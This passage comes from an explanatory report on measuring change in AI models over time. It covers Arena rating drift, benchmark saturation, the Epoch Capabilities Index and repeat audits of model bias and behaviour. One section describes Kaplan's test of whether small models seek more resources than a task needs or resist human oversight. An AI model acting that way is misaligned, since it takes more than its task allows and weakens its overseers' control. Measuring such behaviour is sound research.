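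A lucky early score could produce the pattern that mayerwin was looking for. If a developer publishes the variant with the luckiest early score, its rating will tend to fall as new votes arrive, even though the model stays the same. Always plotting each company's highest-rated model makes this more likely, because the model with the highest score has often been lucky too.

Changes in Arena's data can also move the curves. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it inserted into ordinary chats. The prompts in these battles were longer and harder on average. Arena planned to add similar votes going back to March, and warned that some scores might "shift slightly".

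Open-weight models can help separate such effects from real decline, because downloaded weights run with fixed settings do not get worse. Readers of the dashboard disagreed about whether Chinese open models showed a downward trend. If these models' ratings fell as much as those of closed models of the same age and strength, the curves would give no reason to suspect that providers had changed how they run the closed models. If only the closed models' ratings fell, such a change would be more plausible, though the two groups could still differ in other ways.

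A more direct check is to compare votes between the same two models at different dates. Suppose a closed model beats a fixed open-weight model 64 percent of the time in March and 57 percent in June. Its rating lead has shrunk by about 50 points, and no change in the rest of the pool could have caused that. Different voters or different questions still could have, so the comparison should use similar prompts at both dates. Arena publishes its full leaderboard history, which is enough to draw the dashboard's curves, but this check needs individual votes, and Arena releases only some of them.

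## Capability trends built from changing benchmarks and record-setting models

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to compare AI models, drop out of the record just as models do. Once the best models all score about 95 percent on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell which is best, and developers tend to move on to harder tests.

Replacing old tests changes the mix of questions, which can move the average score even if the models stay the same. To track capability over several years, researchers need to put old and new tests on one scale.

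### How benchmarks wear out

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation, the point at which a test no longer reliably separates the best models. They chose 60 text benchmarks, mostly from developers' technical reports and widely cited papers. For each, they compared the best score on the leaderboard with the fifth best. Their saturation index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the estimated chance error, and close to 0 if the gap is large.

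Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation. About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

There was no measurable difference in saturation between benchmarks with private test questions and those with public ones, though only eight kept their questions private. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, but partly because the formula for the saturation index gives a larger test a lower value for the same model scores. If the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 85, the index is 0.79 for a test with 400 questions and 0.32 for one with 10,000.

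The formula also replaces the number of questions in the usual standard error with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop test size from dominating the index. With the usual standard error, the index for the 400-question test would be 0.01 instead of 0.79, so the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on this choice.

The sample may itself have survivorship bias. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, so the sample probably omits tests that developers quickly abandoned. If those tests saturated fastest, the study understates how quickly benchmarks saturate.

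### Joining old tests to new ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the original version, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

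C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model should score 50 percent when C equals D. The slope α, also called discrimination, sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Arena's ratings use a curve of the same shape, with an opposing model in place of the benchmark.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145 in the index, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI and from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. The same gain in capability can therefore produce a large jump on one benchmark and a small jump on another.

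Models evaluated on several tests place those tests on a common scale. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130, a new test's difficulty is unknown, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73 percent on the old test has a capability of 140. If it scores 27 percent on the new test, the new test's difficulty must be 150. A later model that scores 50 percent on the new test then has a capability of 150, even though it was never evaluated on the old one.

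If only one model connects the tests, any peculiarity of that model affects everything measured with the new test. Suppose it is unusually weak in the new test's subject and scores 12 percent instead of 27. The new test's estimated difficulty is then 160, which adds 10 points to the estimated capability of every later model measured only on that test. In practice researchers also have to estimate the slope, which requires at least two models of different capability scored on both tests.

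Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI lists 41 benchmarks in the index and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the ends of the range provide little information about capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 52 percent instead of 50 raises the capability estimate by less than 1 point, but a score of 97 percent instead of 95 raises it by about 5.

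As with Arena's ratings, the benchmark scores don't determine the level of the scale. They don't determine the size of a point either, so the index needs two anchors. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a similar scale, built from 40 benchmark items, with GPT-4o at zero. Changing the anchors changes every index score and slope, but not the ratio between two slopes.

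### How certain the scores are

Epoch AI now estimates capability, difficulty and slope together with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each. It publishes the average of these values and a 90 percent interval. The table uses a September 2026 file, whose intervals come from an earlier method that repeated the calculation on 500 resampled datasets.

| Model | Release | ECI score | 90% interval |
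|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The anchors have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores, even though their capability isn't known exactly. In this table, the intervals are wider for the oldest and newest models, which strongly influence the slope of a trend.

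The newest models are hard to place because most tests are too easy for them, while few models do well on the hardest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the method for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that there were few tests at that model's level and little overlap between internal and public results. Progress appeared to speed up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend was split at Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if split at Claude Opus 4.6.

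The intervals also depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the full index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5 percent of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. If the index adds mostly mathematics tests, models that are good at mathematics will tend to rise even though they haven't changed.

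*Messier* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 across 74 models between the index and a separate scale built from results on individual tasks, which broadly supports the index's ranking. But trends also depend on the distances between models, and the audit of anchor benchmarks in Zhu's price index showed how much those distances can change while the ranking hardly changes.

### Trend lines through record-setters

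Epoch AI usually fits its trends only to models that scored higher than every earlier model. These trends show how the top score changes over time, but the top score also depends on how many models are tested.

Suppose every model's score comes from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected best score is about 115 among 10 models and about 125 among 100. If 10 models enter one year and 100 the next, the best score will rise by about 10 points on average, although the distribution hasn't changed.

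A record never falls, so it can also rise when the number of new models each year stays constant. With 10 new models a year, the expected record is about 115 after one year, 119 after two and 120 after three. The gains shrink, and even going from 100 models to 1,000 adds only about 7 points. More entrants alone are therefore unlikely to explain a record that rises steadily for years, unless their number grows faster and faster.

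Measurement error can also raise the record, just as luck can raise the best score among several private variants on Arena. On Epoch's September list, Claude Fable 5 set a record less than 1 point above GPT-5.5 Pro, but both scores had intervals about 6 points wide, so the new record may reflect luck more than a real difference.

The record is still the right way to track what the most capable model can do. A government worried that some model could help attackers break into power stations needs to know about the best one, whether it came from better methods or more attempts. But the record doesn't fall when a provider retires the best model, so it can overstate what currently available models can do.

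Using every model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the September file, the median score rose 48 points, from 104 for the 50 models released in 2023 to 152 for the 58 released between January and mid-August 2026. The best score rose 36 points, from 126 to 162. This doesn't establish that typical models improved faster than the best ones, because the 2023 group includes many small open models, such as LLaMA-7B. Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritises testing frontier models and covers smaller ones less consistently, so both the median and the record depend on which models it tests.

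### The change in pace since 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the record score among reasoning models has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among non-reasoning models. These rates come from trend lines through 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models, each of which set a record within its own group.

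The two lines mostly cover different periods. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it overlaps with the reasoning line for less than six months. Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model. The difference in slope may therefore also reflect other changes after 2024, such as developers' heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

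Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* splits all models by date and finds that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. That is just under a doubling of the pace, whereas dividing the models by type gives more than a doubling. The analysis uses data going back to December 2021, but the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Ho and colleagues had found a similar break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling they required to declare an acceleration. They also tested the detection method on simulated histories with a constant rate of progress, and it wrongly found an acceleration in 38 percent of them on average.

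The evidence in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is stronger. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of four measures showed clear acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete) and an index of mathematics tests. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, WeirdML, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers during training, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

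*The Epoch Brief* for 11 November 2026 reported another record score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, was at 169, up from 166 in Lee's earlier analysis. Epoch AI re-estimates scores as new results arrive, so a model's score can rise without any change to the model.

The trend fitted to September's data predicted a record of 168 for 12 November, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to about 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of this range, which suggests faster progress, but one model is weak evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

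### METR's trend on other samples

According to Epoch AI, METR's earlier analyses of the trend in time horizons also used only models that set a record when they came out. For its own report, Epoch AI fitted the time horizon to four samples:

- models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises gradually from one record to the next

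Several small releases in a short time can look like faster progress, and the daily series reduce this effect. Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four samples, which makes the acceleration at the frontier more credible. But both daily series are built from record-setting models, and the list of numbered releases covers only three leading developers, so the agreement doesn't establish what happened to the average model.

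Estimates of when METR's trend accelerated also differ. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates the change to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration.

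The ECI and METR's time horizon may not be independent evidence either. Another forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, suggests that the accelerations in both could come from the same measurement problem, because existing models influence which benchmarks people create. For example, if designers of both measures chose tasks that new models had just begun to solve, both could exaggerate recent gains. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Close agreement is expected if both measures track real capability, but a shared bias could also contribute to it.

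### When test questions become out of date

An old benchmark can still distinguish between models but poorly predict how they will perform on new material. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets whose questions came from dated sources, such as scientific papers and patents. They calculated each model's accuracy for each year of material, then used scores from earlier years to predict scores for later ones. Age in this experiment means the age of the material, not the time since researchers ran the test.

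Prediction errors grew with the age of the material. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all previous years. The pattern also appeared on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the age of the earlier score rose from 1 month to 12.

Two GPT-5.6 models were less accurate on newer papers in a test of predicting scientific citations, but more accurate on newer articles in a test of questions about the news. The same model's score can therefore change because of the dates of the questions.

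Combining old and new questions can also rank the wrong model first. Suppose model P scores 80 percent on old questions and 60 percent on recent ones, while model Q scores 70 and 65 percent. If the benchmark has equal numbers of old and recent questions, P leads by 70 to 67.5, although Q is better on recent questions and may well be the better choice for next year's work. When Thomas and colleagues chose models using yearly forecasts that accounted for time, they roughly halved the share of choices that fell more than 2 percentage points short of the best available model.

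This could also affect a combined scale such as the ECI, which assigns each model a single capability score across old and new tests. If a 2023 model does badly on a 2026 test partly because the material is newer than its training data, the calculation may overestimate how hard the test is for newer models and give them too much credit for passing it. The effect should be smaller for tests that depend little on recent knowledge, such as many mathematics problems.

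## Testing the same model again

Researchers can test one model twice by sending the same prompts to the same model name, with the same settings, on two dates and comparing the answers. Because the comparison involves only one model, the arrival or retirement of other models can't affect it.

A model's answers will differ a little between tests even if the model hasn't changed, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers can measure this noise by repeating the test immediately. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of requests. Two runs of 1,000 requests on the same day could easily differ by 2 percentage points by chance, so a rise from 10 to 12 percent a year later would be weak evidence of a real change.

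A repeat test can show that the answers changed, but usually not why. The provider may have changed how it serves the model or put a different model behind the same name. The scoring may also have changed, which is a particular risk with human raters. Repeat tests also leave out every model that providers have retired by the time of the second test.

### An early dispute over prime numbers

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* On one task, judging whether certain numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June.

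Noise could not explain such a large drop. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also checked how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, and that they reported rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent.

But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get zero, although neither could tell primes from other numbers. GPT-4 had largely switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", which looked like a loss of ability.

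Chen, Zaharia and Zou later changed the test so that half the numbers were composite (not prime). On this mixed test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. Some of the loss may therefore have been real, but the drop was much smaller than in the first results. The March and June versions were separate snapshots, so the study compared two models that OpenAI had offered under one name.

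### The same investment decision a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran a much larger repeat test, sending 248,400 requests on three dates over 13 months. Each request asked a model to act as a venture capitalist and decide whether and how much to invest in a start-up. The start-up's description stayed the same, while the founder's name, gender and university varied.

Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times, so each run took 5,400 requests.

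Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, a hosting company, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service the study used. The repeat test could therefore show that GPT-4.1 had changed, but not whether the other three would have.

GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, but it gave more money to those from elite universities. The table shows the average difference in euros.

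| Extra investment for the elite university (€) | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard over Utah | 29,269 | 17,629 |
| Oxford over Sussex | 16,986 | 16,524 |
| Tsinghua over Harbin | 4,596 | 4,746 |
| Average | 16,950 | 12,966 |

The average preference fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts. Almost the entire drop came from the comparison of Harvard with Utah, so the result is weak evidence of a general decline in GPT-4.1's preference for elite education.

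The drop's statistical significance depends on what counts as an independent observation. If each of the 5,400 answers counts as one, the drop is significant even after correcting for testing nine effects (p = 0.029). But answers about the same name tend to be similar, and when Facchini treated the 36 names as the sample, the drop was no longer significant (p = 0.585 after the correction).

The evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger. A joint test of all nine effects, including those of gender and ethnic origin, found a difference between the two years even with names as the sample (p = 0.005). In 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names. A year later, that difference had disappeared.

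### Five weeks as a measure of noise

Facchini repeated the test in October 2026, five weeks after the second wave, to see how much results vary over a shorter period. GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities was 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 in September. The change over the year was about ten times as large as the change over five weeks.

That ratio probably exaggerates the contrast. Given the error margins, two runs of an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.03, so the observed difference of 0.01 was partly luck. For the effects of gender and of Latinx and Kurdish names, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks.

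Two other models changed more in the same five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in a year. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. A noise estimate from one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

The change in GPT-5.6 Sol was not significant when names were treated as the sample. Its preference had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini interpreted the later drop as instability rather than drift.

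Claude's preference nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000, and the change was statistically robust. But the October run may have been unusual. The first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, which Facchini describes as two serving regimes. One repeat isn't enough to tell whether Claude had changed lastingly or varies this much from run to run.

### Originals and their successors

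Facchini also compared each of the four original models with the successor that its provider offered in September 2026. The table uses September 2026 results for both OpenAI models, but for the other three providers, the original's results are a year older than the successor's.

| Original and successor | Preference for elite universities (€) | Preference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 to 24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 |
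| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 to 21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 to 75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 to Mistral Large 2512 | 24,084 to 19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

The two measures move in opposite directions for two of the four pairs. Mistral's successor, for example, had a smaller preference in euros but more than twice the preference in standard deviations, because the standard deviation of its amounts was only €39,000, compared with €106,000 for the original. Someone could therefore cite this study as evidence either that Mistral's bias had doubled or that it had shrunk.

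Of the changes in this preference, only DeepSeek's remained significant after Facchini corrected for all 36 comparisons. The original model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the gap in amounts shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An analysis of those amounts alone would have missed the growing bias in who got funded.

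Three of the comparisons are hard to interpret because the tests were a year apart, and a change in how the provider served its models could have affected the results. The OpenAI pair gives an idea of how much this can matter. When both models were tested on the same day in 2026, the successor's preference was €12,021 larger than GPT-4.1's. If GPT-4.1 had been unavailable in 2026 and Facchini had used its 2025 result, the difference would have been €8,037, about a third less.

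Five weeks after the same-day comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference had fallen to about €12,000, slightly less than GPT-4.1's. Comparing two models on one date can therefore mislead if either varies a lot between runs.

The direction of the preference was much more stable than its size. All 16 runs of the original pitch favoured the elite universities. In October, Facchini also tested pitches for five other start-ups, in fields such as finance and health. The preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

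Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result applies only to one model on one date. The evidence that the models are biased in the same direction is good, though every run used the same six universities. The explanation came after the first two waves, so those results are consistent with it but were not an independent test of it.

### How much warning providers give

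An audit can remain in use long after the model changes. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of an automated hiring tool for up to a year. To find out whether providers would tell an auditor about a change in that time, Facchini coded 43 passages from the documents and contracts of the five AI developers and Together AI.

| Company | Promised notice before retirement | Notice for the model in the study |
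|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | none for stable models | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | not retired |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | only a removal date found (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

No promise covered a full year, and OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

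Providers usually publish the dates when they retire or replace a model, but rarely the dates when they change how they serve it. OpenAI says in its documents that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but the documents don't show whether such a change affected GPT-4.1 between the two tests. One change with a known date came on 1 July 2026, when Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

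One person coded the documents with help from a language model, so it is unknown whether another reader would have classified the passages the same way. Large customers may also have private contracts with stronger guarantees.

### Smaller cases from 2026

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), a GPT-4o snapshot seemed to change completely within a few weeks. An AI agent chose among 11 ways of approaching a task, GPT-4o judged its answers, and the agent became more likely to choose the approaches that won. Liu measured how much training the agent on text tasks beforehand changed the approaches it favoured on visual tasks. On this measure, zero means no effect, and Liu considered anything above about 0.5 substantial.

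In May, the effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs and was never below 0.74. In June, the same snapshot showed an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. But when Liu tested the snapshot again on 27 June through a different service, the effect returned, averaging about 1.0 to 1.25.

The exact zeros look more like a technical fault than a change in GPT-4o's preferences. The agent chose its approaches partly at random and adjusted them after each verdict, so even a judge with no preferences should have produced small differences between runs. Exact zeros would make sense if the agent never received a usable verdict.

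Both the May and June batches went through an intermediary, which could have caused such a fault. Liu describes the 27 June test in one passage as a replication on OpenAI's official API, but says in another that no official replication took place. Running the test eight times in June didn't help show whether the intermediary was at fault, because it could have affected every run.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a less visible kind of change, although its name refers to a fixed snapshot. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested the model as part of a study of 20 moral dilemmas. The model has an adaptive setting in which it controls how much it reasons before answering, and the amount of reasoning was the least stable part of the system.

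The setting a researcher requests may be a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5 percent of requests. When Huang instead gave it a budget of 8,000 tokens, it used a median of seven.

With reasoning turned off, a measure of how much the order of the options affected Sonnet 4.6's answers also moved by 0.09 over seven weeks. That is small compared with the study's largest wording effects, which reached about 0.9. But Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort about two weeks after the other settings, so any difference between those results may partly reflect the passage of time.

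Huang also sent identical prompts to three models days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 percent of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched only 85.6 percent of the time, but its average position on the dilemmas barely moved because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

Luna's answers were no more consistent after about three days than after two weeks, which suggests that the model is variable. However, the three-day comparison had only 126 answers. A researcher who looked only at the share of answers that changed could easily mistake this variability for drift.

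In a third case, Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API alias. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is useful evidence of what customers received under that alias, but it doesn't show that any one model changed. Kaplan adds that the researchers did not state how small a change their study could detect.

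Some repeat tests show little change. Facchini cites a 2025 study by Yang Chen and colleagues, which found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 responded largely the same way to tests of 18 biases in management decisions.

### The smallest change a test can detect

Kaplan's method, published in October 2026, estimates the smallest change a test can reliably detect. Without that figure, a report of "no change" may only mean that the test was too small.

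Kaplan tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of 30 questions measured self-interest, such as whether a model would seek more resources than its task required. Another 30 measured whether a model would accept human oversight. Each of these 60 questions had six wordings. A third set contained 35 harmful requests with one wording each. Another language model classified the answers.

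Each model version answered every question twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5 percent level.

The smallest reliably detectable change is:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

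A real change of this size has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result. The factor of 2.8 is 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, plus 0.84, the extra margin needed for an 80 percent chance of passing it. The table gives the result for three of Kaplan's comparisons.

| Smallest detectable change (percentage points) | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
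| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Small changes are easier to detect when a model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired answer to about 95 percent of the self-interest questions, compared with about 63 percent for Llama. The test of harmful requests was weak mainly because it was short, and it could easily have missed a rise in harmful answers from 10 to 20 percent.

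Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. To detect a change of 5 points instead of 14.7, the harmful-request test would need about 300 questions instead of 35. Improving the classifier would help much less, since it accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability.

The same reasoning helps explain the uncertain result for GPT-4.1. With a sample of 36 names, Facchini's test could reliably detect a change in the elite preference only of at least 0.18 standard deviations. A real change of 0.10 would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of being statistically significant, even before the correction for multiple tests. Detecting it reliably would take about 120 names. More requests about the same 36 names would help less, because much of the uncertainty comes from differences between names.

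Kaplan also reports how large a change a test could have missed when it found none. Facchini did a similar analysis for GPT-4.1 and could rule out a change of 0.20 for five of the nine effects, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 for any of them.

To check that the method could detect real changes, Kaplan trained versions of the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a version of Qwen trained on three-quarters harmful advice scored 1.2 points worse on self-interest than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points worse.

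A repeat test could therefore miss a large change in a model's weights if the model reasons before answering. It could also show a large change in behaviour when the provider has only reduced the amount of reasoning. This makes the instability Huang found in Sonnet 4.6 more important than it might seem.

Kaplan has tested the method only on deliberate changes to two small models, not on a provider's update. Scores for the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, although the weights were identical. Running the test twice in a row on one server can therefore underestimate the noise between two dates.

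### What to record

A researcher who may want to repeat a test should save both the model name sent with each request and the name the provider returns with each answer. Facchini did not save the returned names in 2025. A year later, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so the only evidence that the first answers came from GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests.

Matching model names don't rule out a change in how the provider serves the model. In the 2026 waves, the requested and returned names matched for every answer, including those from Claude Fable 5.1, whose results shifted within five weeks. Some providers also return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the system configuration. Facchini recommends treating a change in this code as a reason to repeat an audit.

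The record should include the date, the settings and any intermediary between the researcher and the provider. For models that reason, it should also include the number of reasoning tokens used. Saving the full text of every prompt lets researchers rule out accidental changes in wording. Facchini's prompt files from 2025 and 2026 were byte-for-byte identical.

Raw answers matter because software can fail to read some of them. For Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, Huang's software initially read only 65 percent of the answers to the main yes-or-no questions. Nearly all the others were clear, but the model had put them in bold with a full stop inside the formatting. The software was more likely to read answers on dilemmas where the model had a strong view, so dropping the unread answers would have biased the results.

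This is a form of attrition within a single wave. Facchini found a similar pattern in Claude's October answers, which broke the required format more often for founders with minority names. Only 251 answers in the whole study had this problem, and all of them were recoverable from the saved text.

Repeat runs should take place both on the same day and on nearby days, since a fault or a busy server can affect a whole batch. Facchini also recommends alternating between models and randomising prompt order. The October wave ran the start-ups in the same order for every model, so a difference between two start-ups could also reflect the time of day.

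Two waves a year apart can't show when a change happened or whether it was gradual. A smaller test every month would narrow down the date, which researchers could compare with the provider's announcements. Researchers have little time left to collect more data on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI plans to shut the model down on 14 January 2027.

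## When the judges change and the models do not

A model's ratings can fall because the people rating it have become harder to please. Rising standards explain complaints that a chatbot "got dumber" as well as a hidden downgrade does. To tell the two apart, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged models over a long period.

Chatbot Arena's voting records come close to providing this. A visitor who has read two anonymous answers can choose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment, because the voter has to compare the answers with their own standard and not just with each other. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes to test whether people became harsher towards models that had not changed.

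They assume a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below the voter's threshold. Suppose two answers are worth 5 and 6 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5.5 picks the second answer, while a voter with a threshold of 6.5 rejects both, even though both agree that the second answer is better.

### The same pairs over time

The public log contains 1,795,852 votes from 1 May 2023, just after the "both are bad" button appeared, to 14 August 2024. Chen and colleagues kept only votes between two "frozen" models, meaning dated snapshots or models with fixed open weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. Their regression was:

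B(i,p,t) = α(p) + β × months(t) + γ × x(i) + ε(i,p,t)

B equals 1 if vote i, on pair p at time t, is "both are bad", and 0 otherwise. The term α(p) is a fixed effect for the pair, months(t) counts the months since 1 May 2023, and x(i) stands for optional details of the prompt, such as its language. The coefficient β is the monthly change in the chance that voters reject both answers from the same pair.

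The pair effect absorbs each pair's usual rejection rate, so β depends only on changes within pairs and not on changes in the mix of pairs. This matters because Arena kept adding and removing models, and LMSYS deliberately collected more votes on pairs of similar strength.

Chen and colleagues found that the rejection rate rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 percent. The standard error of 0.18 allows for events that affect all votes in the same week, and would have been 0.07 without that allowance.

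A simpler comparison used the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from an average of 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rise was about 1.5 percentage points a month.

Attrition among the models still limits what the study can show about the full period. Voters cast 92 percent of their votes in 2024, and the median pair, weighted by votes, was in use for only 2.1 months. Of the twelve frozen models that took part in May 2023, eleven had left by the end of August, and the last, GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot, left in June 2024. No pair therefore connects the first month directly to the last, so the long-run trend depends on a chain of overlapping pairs.

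The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact rate, which varies between estimates. The estimated rate was 1.54 points a month for pairs with votes spanning at least three months and 1.10 for those spanning at least six. Estimated separately for each month, the rejection rate for the same pairs was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December and 17.8 points above it by August 2024, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month. Part of the August figure probably comes from a jump in the final week, when traffic surged. Leaving out that week lowers the main estimate from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month.

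### Why the overall rejection rate barely moved

Across all battles, voters rejected both answers 19.4 percent of the time in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that AI had not improved.

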